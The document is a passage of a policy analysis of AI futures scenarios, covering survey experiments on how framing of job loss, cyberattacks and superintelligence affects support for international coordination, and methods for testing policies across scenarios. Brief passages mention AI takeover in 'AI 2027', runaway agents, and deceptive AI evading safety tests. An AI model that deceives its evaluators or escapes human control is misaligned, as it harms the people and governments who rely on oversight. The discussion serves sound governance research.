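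In the model Sinha describes, a trailing country that would exploit a pause stops doing so when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. He observes that Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. If the model is right, the US would do more for an agreement by showing Chinese researchers what OpenAI's agents did in July than by restricting China's chips. Chinese officials have become more willing to discuss the danger since 2024. If the US unilaterally offered to limit its own companies, it would become clearer whether China would accept limits on its companies too. ChinaTalk estimates that the US could sustain such limits for several months.

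## Whether framing changes support for international coordination

The claim that framing matters for international coordination could mean that writers who stress a certain risk recommend more coordination, or that people who read about that risk come to support coordination. Judging by their recommendations, the claim about writers holds only loosely. For example, Anthropic and AI Futures Project both expect very capable AI soon, but Anthropic wants a longer American lead and AI Futures Project wants an agreed slowdown.

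Testing the claim about readers requires an experiment. People who have read *AI 2027* may well support a treaty more than other people do, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read it. If researchers randomly assign what people read, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the text.

### Why the three risks might differ

There are reasons to expect some risks to make a better case for coordination than others.

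| Risk | Does the harm cross borders? | Can one state protect itself alone? | What could a state gain by breaking an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Partly, through lost tax revenue and foreign competition | Mostly, if it can afford benefits and retraining | Investment, by taxing companies less than its neighbours do |
| Cyberattacks | Often | Partly, by securing its own systems, but it can't arrest hackers abroad | Access to rivals' secrets, and damage to rivals |
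| Loss of control of very capable AI | Yes, possibly everywhere | No, if another state builds the AI | A decisive lead, if the AI stays under control |

A reader who considered only whether a harm crosses borders and whether a country can protect itself from it would support coordination least for job loss and most for loss of control. If countries can gain by cheating, an agreement is harder to keep but no less necessary.

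None of this is evidence of how real readers respond. Someone who learns that AI could escape human control may want a treaty, or may want their own country to build it first and more carefully.

### Reading about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early experiment on this in 2019. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their report for a research centre on AI governance, describes how they surveyed Americans about an AI arms race with China. All 2,000 respondents first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. One group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three short news articles:

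- The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said how much they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

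On average, participants weakly agreed with both statements. None of the articles clearly changed support for cooperation. The only effect GovAI reports is that the article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but GovAI doesn't say what scale that figure refers to.

Even that effect may not be real. The article quoting Hawking described the same danger and had no such effect. With three articles and two statements, the researchers also had six chances to find something. If the articles had no effect at all and the six tests were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold with a probability of

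1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26.

The lack of an effect on cooperation isn't conclusive either, because the groups were fairly small. Suppose about half of people support a policy and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups. Each group then needs roughly

n = 3.92 / d²

people. With 500 people in each group, d is about 0.09, so an experiment of this size could easily miss an article that raised support by five percentage points. The group that read no article had also just read about an arms race, so the experiment can't show how the idea of a race affects people who weren't already thinking about one.

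Support for cooperation was almost unrelated to support for more military AI, with a correlation of −0.05. This may explain why polls on the subject seem to contradict each other. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competitive race. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. RAND asked people to rate the importance of American dominance from 0 to 10, while Change Research made them choose between leading and having stricter rules, so the same person could rate dominance an 8 and still choose stricter rules.

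### Headlines about extinction

Some critics fear that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

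The existential headlines raised people's average rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up a point and nobody else changing their rating.

The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. The next, larger experiment found no such effect. In every group, people thought immediate harms, including job losses, were more likely than existential ones.

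A campaigner who writes about superintelligence therefore probably won't make readers care less about their jobs. But readers who find a danger more plausible may still not support a treaty against it. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI governance in one of the experiments, but they don't report the result in the main text of their article.

### The messages people say they would act on

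Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last.

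This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't show whether any of them works. One message would come first even if none of the 18 raised support for regulation. The study had no comparison group that saw no messages, and it didn't test a theme about cyberattacks or ask about international agreements. The researchers wanted to find ways of mobilising the public, and one of them works for the Centre for Future Generations.

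They suggest that the extinction message does badly because people avoid reminders of death, find it hard to relate to dangers unlike anything they have experienced, and underestimate exponential growth. This last tendency, they think, makes *AI 2027* in particular feel unrealistic. These explanations are plausible, but the message test doesn't show which of them are right. A detailed scenario may also affect readers differently from a one-sentence message, since experiments on the conjunction fallacy suggest that added detail can make a story seem more likely.

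If the ranking is right, the risk that gets the most attention, job loss, is also the one a state can best deal with alone, which is a problem for anyone who wants a treaty. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about everyday harms can create demand for measures against AI risks in general. But people angry about losing their jobs may demand only retraining and benefits. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

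### Rules for work, policing and war

The closest thing to a comparison across risks is a much larger experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or through international collaboration. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

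The survey covered AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, and introduced each topic with a balanced account of its benefits and risks. Across all three, people chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. They chose proposals for international rules only about three points more often than proposals for national rules (about 51.5% versus 48.5% of the time).

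The preference for international rules was modest for workplaces and policing and stronger for warfare. This fits Lundgren and Tallberg's explanation that people want more coordination when harm crosses borders. But warfare differs from office work in many other ways, and people were already used to arms treaties. The study presented each topic in a balanced way, so it measured opinions about different uses of AI, not how an alarming story changes them. It didn't cover cyberattacks or superintelligence.

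The results by country are less encouraging for a treaty, because an agreement on the most capable AI depends most on the United States and China. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules.

People who thought AI was risky cared more about safety relative to innovation. People who already favoured solving global problems together, even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty, were more supportive of international rules. A frightening scenario might therefore make readers want safer AI without making them more supportive of international rules.

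Li (2026) reports more hopeful findings in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*. People who think AI benefits society and who support international cooperation also report more trust in a wide range of actors, including rivals, so stories about shared benefits might increase support for coordination. But this is only a correlation, and trusting people may be more willing to cooperate whatever stories they read.

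### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments measures how support for international coordination differs between job loss, cyberattack and superintelligence framings. A search found no other experiment that does, though one may exist.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give each person one of three scenarios of equal length, or no scenario, and then ask everyone the same question, such as whether they would support a binding agreement with inspections if it delayed useful AI products by two years. The question needs to include a downside, such as this delay, because almost anyone will agree to cooperation without one.

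Detecting a five-point difference between any two groups would take about 1,570 people in each, or roughly 6,300 in all. A three-point difference would take about 4,360 in each, or over 17,000 in all.

The scenarios are hard to make comparable. Extinction is much worse than unemployment, so if the superintelligence scenario raised support the most, the reason could be the size of the harm rather than the kind of risk. Researchers could include a catastrophic cyberattack and a small accident with a very capable AI to separate the two. They would also need to repeat the experiment with officials, who may not react as the public does.

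### What 32 people said about five futures

Britain's Government Office for Science, which wrote the first set of scenarios, did show them to members of the public, but in a small exercise with a different purpose. It hired the research company Thinks, which brought together 32 people in three locations, chosen for their varied backgrounds and opinions of AI. Each person attended one workshop in person and one online.

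In the first, they discussed the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on AI, read summaries of the five scenarios, and returned to those priorities. In the second, they ranked the risks and opportunities and discussed who should do what about them.

The participants liked AI Disappoints best because it avoided most of the dangers. One said that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They saw AI Disrupts the Workforce, including the backlash, as inevitable, and wondered how an economy could grow if a nation of unemployed people had no money to spend. They thought living in Unpredictable Advanced AI would be frightening and chaotic. AI "Wild West" made them feel powerless, and some said that Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge scared them because they couldn't imagine what such AI would do.

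Their remedies were mostly domestic. They wanted the government to regulate AI companies, stop employers from making people redundant, and pay for retraining through taxes. They also gave responsibilities to organisations that use AI, to schools and universities, and to individuals. The Government Office for Science lists stronger international collaboration among the policies likely to help in any future, but it based this on its own analysis of the scenarios.

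The exercise doesn't show that participants opposed international coordination, because global cooperation, one of the five uncertainties behind the scenarios, wasn't among the four factors they had to prioritise. It also can't show how any one scenario affected their opinions, because everyone saw all five and there was no comparison group. Participants had already expressed more concern than excitement about AI before seeing the scenarios, so the scenarios were not the only reason for their worries.

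### How a published future can change the real one

Governments and companies can also react to a scenario in ways that make it more or less likely to come true. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity. Optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent, which may speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Shared expectations can also help people plan safety research and regulation for the same period. But forecasters and AI companies belong to overlapping social circles, so a mistake can spread among them and begin to look like a consensus.

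A scenario about a race could lead governments to race even if it doesn't change their opinion of the danger. In the invented payoffs for losing control of AI, winning the race is worth 1, losing it is worth −1 and a catastrophe is worth −9. Suppose a government puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if one country continues and 25% if both do. Stopping is its better choice only if it thinks its rival has less than about a 74% chance of racing. If a widely read scenario raises its estimate of that chance from 60% to 80%, it will race. Its rival may read the same scenario and do the same.

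A warning has the opposite effect. If the scenario also convinces the government that the risks are 30% and 35%, the threshold rises to about 89%, so a government that thinks its rival has an 80% chance of racing will still stop. *AI 2027* contains both messages, since its countries race and then nearly everyone dies. Its effect on a government would depend on which message officials found more convincing.

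Critics of "AI race" language worry mostly about the first effect. In 2019, Pascal and Hwang argued in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that a mix of competition and cooperation with China would serve American interests better. More recently, Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warned that talk of a race could deepen mistrust between the two countries when they most need to cooperate.

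*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues more specifically that the race narrative holds back regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to toothless statements of principle. It gives the example of Senator Ted Cruz, who argued in 2025 that the US would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

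These examples show that people use race language to argue against regulation, but not that the language changes the outcome. A senator who dislikes regulation would probably oppose it anyway and might find another argument. Race language can also support more rules, as when Anthropic uses competition with China to argue for stricter chip controls. The competition is also partly real, whatever words people use. American and Chinese companies compete for customers, and each government has reasons to fear the other's military AI.

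The events of 2026 don't settle the argument, because nobody can observe what the US and China would have agreed to without years of talk about a race. The two governments agreed to a channel for AI incidents while American leaders were still using race language, so such language doesn't rule out cooperation. But a critic could reply that a hotline and a dialogue are the sort of weak measures that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* would lead us to expect.

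Warnings are just as hard to assess. Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a fictional future that affected both public opinion and policy. They think it worked partly because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. AI has no such precedent, though the attack on Hugging Face may have made runaway agents easier to imagine. If a warning about AI led governments to act in time, the disaster wouldn't happen, and many people would conclude that the warning had been wrong.

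## Comparing scenarios and testing policies across them

After reading five scenarios, officials still have to compare them and work out which policy does best across all five. Both steps usually involve numbers that are easy to misread.

### Six-sided charts

GO-Science draws each of its scenarios as a radar chart with six axes, one for each uncertainty. Readers can see at a glance that Open Frontier scores high on open access, and Take-Off on capability and job displacement.

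The shapes are much less useful for judging how similar two futures are. Transformation Economy and Take-Off, for example, differ most on security.

| Axis | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Distribution and access | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Security | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Adoption | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Labour displacement | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
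| Total | 18 | 18 | 8 |

Both scenarios' scores total 18, but the totals aren't meaningful because a high score is good on some axes and bad on others. GO-Science's description of the Augmented Growth chart says the scenario is "comparatively weaker in Displacement", although a low score there means that fewer people lose their jobs. Some of the descriptions also don't match the scores in the scenario headings. For example, Slow Burn has about 5 for security and just above 0 for displacement in one description, but 4 and 1 in the headings.

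Adding up the differences doesn't work much better. The total is 8 for this pair but 10 for Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. By this measure, Transformation Economy is closer to a world that has lost control of its AI than to Augmented Growth, which has equally capable AI and a healthier job market. The scores only put outcomes in order, so going from 1 to 2 on security may matter more or less than going from 4 to 5. Equal scores can also hide large differences. In Transformation Economy, a 1 for cooperation mostly means that countries like Britain depend on foreign AI and have little bargaining power, while in Take-Off it means an arms race as tense as the Cold War.

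Readers may also compare the areas of the shapes, but area depends on the order of the axes. It is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring scores. This sum is 54 for Transformation Economy and 46 for Take-Off, so Transformation Economy's shape is about 17% larger. If the order were capability, displacement, adoption, distribution, security and cooperation, the sums would be 48 and 61, and Take-Off's shape would be about 27% larger.

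It is safer to ask which axes matter for a particular policy. An official planning unemployment benefits could treat these two futures as fairly similar, but an official responsible for protecting power stations could not.

### Numbers taken from a story

The Centre for Future Generations compares its scenarios using estimates of the computing power in each year's largest training run and the share of AI research that AI can do. It considered giving the likelihood of each scenario, but decided instead to focus readers on how each future could come about.

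The estimates for training runs start from xAI's Grok 3, at about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. The largest run then grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 in Take-off. The centre also reduces this growth over time because electricity, chips and data may run short, using a rate of 0.7 for Plateau and 0.9 for Take-off. If that means multiplying the growth factor by the rate each year, growth over the first three years is

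Plateau: 2.5 × 1.75 × 1.225 ≈ 5.4

Take-off: 3.5 × 3.15 × 2.835 ≈ 31.3

so the largest run in Take-off is nearly six times the size of Plateau's.

For research, the centre uses RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks from METR. A score of 0 matches the solution the AI starts with, and 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best AI scored 0.75 in 2024. The score typically rises by 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slower scenarios and by 0.2 to 0.25 in the faster ones, up to a practical ceiling of about 1.7.

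These figures are easier to interpret than a 3 or a 4 for security, but they aren't independent evidence for the scenarios, because the centre derived them largely from the storylines. In Diplomacy, for example, training runs grow more slowly after a major incident because the team lowered its estimate at that point. The centre calls its RE-Bench figures "demonstrative only" and advises readers to compare trends instead of individual values. It also warns that two futures could have training runs of similar size but very different AI.

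RE-Bench also measures little of what matters most at the top of the scale. From 2029, the two endings of Take-off have identical scores, although people lose control of AI in only one of them.

*The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, urges governments to pair scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections. This is good advice, mainly because officials can later compare the projections with what happened.

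### A table of policies and futures

Officials can stress-test several policies by making a table with a row for each policy and a column for each future. GO-Science's guidance suggests questions about each combination, such as what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what officials should start or stop doing now. The answers are usually words, but numbers show the trade-offs more clearly. In the invented example below, a higher number means a worse loss.

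| Policy | AI progress slows | Progress continues | AI takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| Domestic measures | 2 | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| International agreement | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Regret is how much worse a policy does in a future than the best available policy would have done there. If AI takes off, waiting has a loss of 20 and the agreement, which does best, has a loss of 6, so waiting has a regret of 20 − 6 = 14. The agreement's largest regret is 5, in the slow future, where waiting would have had no loss. A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible would choose the agreement.

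Now suppose the three futures have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. The expected losses are

Wait: 0.6 × 0 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05 × 20 = 2.4

Domestic measures: 0.6 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.05 × 14 = 2.95

International agreement: 0.6 × 5 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.05 × 6 = 4.7

so waiting is best and the agreement is worst. Waiting also has the smallest regret if the writer leaves out the take-off future, because the largest regrets become 1, 2 and 5. The person who chooses the futures and decides whether to give probabilities can therefore determine which policy wins, even if everyone agrees on the losses.

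The Department of Health and Social Care used only three of GO-Science's five futures when it adapted them for health policy. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier, because it wanted to know how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. But in Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, so the department's set could miss the risk that hospitals pay for systems patients reject. Leaving the slow future out of the invented table reduces the agreement's largest regret from 5 to 1.

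Even rough probabilities can help officials choose a policy. If the slow and continued futures keep their ratio of 60 to 35, waiting has the lowest expected loss when the chance of take-off is below about 13%. Domestic measures are best between about 13% and 22%, and the agreement is best above that. Two officials who put the chance at 1% and 10% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because waiting is best at both estimates. They would need to resolve it if their estimates were 10% and 25%, because the higher estimate favors the agreement.

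A policy's regret also depends on which other policies are in the table. Suppose someone adds a subsidy for AI companies that gains 4 in the slow future but loses 4 and 25 in the others. Its largest regret is 19, the highest of any policy, so nobody minimising regret would choose it. Yet adding it raises the agreement's largest regret to 9, which makes domestic measures the best choice, with a largest regret of 8.

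The agreement's loss of 6 if AI takes off is probably the most questionable number in the table, because it depends on states complying. If they cheated and the loss were 16, domestic measures would have the smallest maximum regret, at 2. A loss of 16 seems more realistic in GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, which has the lowest cooperation score.

### Simulating thousands of futures

A computer can test a policy in far more futures than anyone could write. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a way to do this, called robust decision making, in a 2003 RAND report. It works roughly as follows:

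1. Analysts take a proposed policy, list the uncertain factors that affect it and choose a range for each.
2. A computer simulates the policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of those factors.
3. The analysts mark the runs in which the policy fails by some standard, such as a maximum cost or regret.
4. A program searches for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share.
5. The analysts change the policy to cope with those conditions and run the simulations again.

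The search in step 4 is called scenario discovery, and David Groves and Lempert described a method for it in 2007. The analysis produces the scenarios instead of starting with them, and each one describes the circumstances in which a particular policy fails.

Korinek and colleagues' model of job loss multiplies four assumptions, each of which can take a modest, substantial or extreme value. The three published scenarios set all four assumptions to the same level, but the values can be combined in 3^4 = 81 ways. A hypothetical retraining scheme that fails when people lose more than 10% of their work would fail in one of the published scenarios and in 18 of the 81 combinations. Testing it against only the published scenarios would therefore miss 17 of the 18 combinations in which it fails.

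The scheme fails in 13 of the 16 combinations (81%) in which all four assumptions are at least substantial, and these make up 72% of its 18 failures. Analysts want both percentages to be high, but a stricter condition on the assumptions usually raises the first and lowers the second. If AI can affect half of all tasks and firms use it for 60% of those, the scheme fails in 8 of 9 combinations, but these make up only 44% of the failures.

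None of these percentages is a probability, since nobody has claimed that the 81 combinations are equally likely.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, list Dutch flood defence, US military planning and bank supervision as fields that plan for many futures in a similar way. Flood planners have long records of water levels and good models of how water moves. AI policy writers have usable economic models, but nothing comparable for predicting whether a state would cheat on an agreement or whether a safety test would catch a deceptive AI. In models of an AI race, the chance of catastrophe has to come from surveys or guesses, so running one 10,000 times would mainly show what follows from those estimates.

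There is also no agreed standard for when a policy has failed. People could probably agree on one for a retraining scheme, but it would be much harder to agree on one for a treaty that delayed both a catastrophe and a cure for cancer.

### Putting a policy inside a story

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025), AI Futures Project, which was planning a scenario of its own recommendations, proposed testing a policy without a model, by having its supporters write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The team thinks many proposals for dealing with AGI fail this test, and that finding where they fail can improve them.

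One of its examples is strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its AI causes even if the company was careful. In a story like *AI 2027*, a liability law passed in 2026 might prevent some risky public releases. But the law doesn't change the ending, because no court is left to make the company pay once OpenBrain's AI has taken over.

AI Futures Project accepts that supporters of liability may find this story implausible. If the main danger is criminals misusing AI, courts will still exist afterwards and can make the company pay for the harm. The team finds such disagreements useful because people can then argue about which future is more likely.

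The test is good at exposing a missing step, and here it also helps identify ways to repair the policy. A law could require developers to carry insurance, or fine them for near misses while courts still exist to impose the fines. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a suitable case for such a fine, since both the victim and the company responsible were known.

However, a writer who starts from a disaster will give no credit to a law that would have prevented it. For example, the threat of paying damages might persuade OpenBrain not to train a dangerous model. The tester also controls the plot, and so can make the policy succeed or fail. It would be fairer to test the policy in two stories, one written by a supporter and one by an opponent.

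### Thirty people in Ottawa

Officials can also discuss several futures in a workshop. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes one that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, spent 26 March 2025 discussing five futures for 2030.

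In AI Stall, AI is barely better than today's. In Precarious Precipice, it is close to human level. The other three scenarios have superintelligence, controlled by several rivals, by one actor, or by nobody.

Participants who discussed the AI Stall scenario concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even without further breakthroughs. They also worried that security services would be too slow to notice or adapt. Intelligence officials are well placed to judge that risk, which a model of AI progress would probably not capture.

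Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort policies into two groups. "No regrets" policies, such as incident monitoring and whistleblower protection, would help in most or all of the scenarios. "Necessary bets", such as setting up a way to stop anyone from building superintelligence until there is evidence that people can control it, would mainly help in one scenario. Governments would normally carry out the no-regrets policies and only prepare the necessary bets. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may need to implement both as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the downsides of acting now are relatively small compared with the potential harm.

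That is reasonable for emergency plans and research, but some of the policies conflict. Those for AI Stall include removing regulations that slow the adoption of AI, while those for Precarious Precipice include international limits on how much of society AI can run. A government can't fully implement both sets of policies, though it can prepare for both scenarios.

The choice of futures also affects which policies seem to be no-regrets policies. The organisers chose futures that would draw attention to neglected dangers, and three of the five contain superintelligence. A policy that helps only against superintelligence would therefore help in most of them.

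### Forecasts that depend on a choice

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for measuring how much a policy would change the odds of a bad outcome, which neither a table nor a workshop does. These forecasts estimate what will happen if a government makes a certain choice. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance of a major AI cyberattack by 2030 if the US and China sign a treaty, and again if they don't.

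The difference between the forecast risk of an attack with a treaty and without one isn't necessarily the effect of the treaty. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the world is dangerous and a 70% chance that it is calm. Without a treaty, the chance of an attack is 40% in the dangerous world and 10% in the calm one, and a treaty would cut each chance by a quarter. Governments are more willing to sign when they are frightened, so they sign 80% of the time in the dangerous world and 10% in the calm one. A perfect forecaster would give a 25% chance of an attack if they sign and 13% if they don't, so the treaty would appear to nearly double the risk even though it reduces the risk in both worlds.

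Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by first specifying the state of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute did this when it asked economists about retraining, assuming rapid AI progress. The policy also has to be specific, which the mitigations in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues were not.

### Deciding when to change course

A government can also start with one policy and decide in advance what evidence would make it switch. In the invented table, an official who puts the chance of take-off at 5% should wait, but should change to domestic measures if that estimate rises above 13%. That would take evidence about 2.8 times as likely to appear if AI is going to take off as if it isn't. Switching to the agreement would take evidence 5.4 times as likely. Rising investment in data centres might not be enough, because it would probably happen in the continued future too.

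Sarma and colleagues think different policies should respond to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what an AI can do in tests before its release, since an AI that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses and falling wages. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues qualify the advice about workers. Governments need years to pass the laws and build the systems for better unemployment insurance and retraining, so they have to start before many people lose their jobs. Treaty negotiations also have to start early, because if they take three years, governments that wait until a treaty is clearly the best policy will get it three years late.

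Sarma and colleagues also list five areas to monitor: AI's ability to reason about new problems, its share of AI research, its economic effects, spending on computing power, and abilities that matter for national security. Their table shows why these signs shouldn't trigger policies automatically. In it, the best AI is well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, but another chapter of the same report lists a score of about 85% for one model. The table also lists FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as an example of AI's limits. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A government that reviewed these signs once a year would have missed the change.

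### What a government has to be able to do

In Mengesha and colleagues' capability-based planning, a government works out what it needs to be able to do in a crisis, without trying to predict which crisis will come. They use COVID-19 as a warning. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

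They collected nearly 30 crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To get variety, they described each group by three yes/no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They also listed 65 capabilities, such as cutting off an AI system that people are already using. For each scenario, they asked five questions about a capability:

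- Does the crisis create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it help?
- How much harm would using it cause?

A government can then apply whichever rule suits its goals. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in many scenarios without causing severe harm, while another might consider only those that change the course of a crisis.

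So far, the team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and it treats the results as tentative. Getting government institutions ready to respond and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, except the one that counts only decisive capabilities. Under that rule, getting institutions ready qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use qualified in 32%. Up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable in a single loss-of-control scenario, so a government with most of them might still fail.

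Mengesha and colleagues criticise *AI Scenarios 2030* for exploring possible worlds without focusing on what the government must be able to do in them, though they accept that this may be a necessary first step. The criticism is fair, but GO-Science leaves that work to departments, and the health department has begun it. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a bigger problem is that no organisation is responsible for combining the results. They find the opposite fault in the official list of risks, which requires an estimate of likelihood and leaves out emerging risks more than two years away.

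Mengesha and colleagues' own set has a gap too, because every scenario in it is a crisis. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, they chose the most severe. Their ratings include the harm from using a capability but not the cost of maintaining it for a crisis that never comes. This is like removing the slow future from the invented table, which makes an international agreement look better. They acknowledge that when scenarios have no weights, the choice of scenarios acts as the weighting. They give the example of an American set in which 12 of 15 scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities the government drew from it.

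Two of their recommendations require so few resources that they make sense even if AI progress slows. Governments could name the institution that would lead the response to each kind of crisis, and check whether it already has working relationships with the AI companies, regulators and allies it would need.
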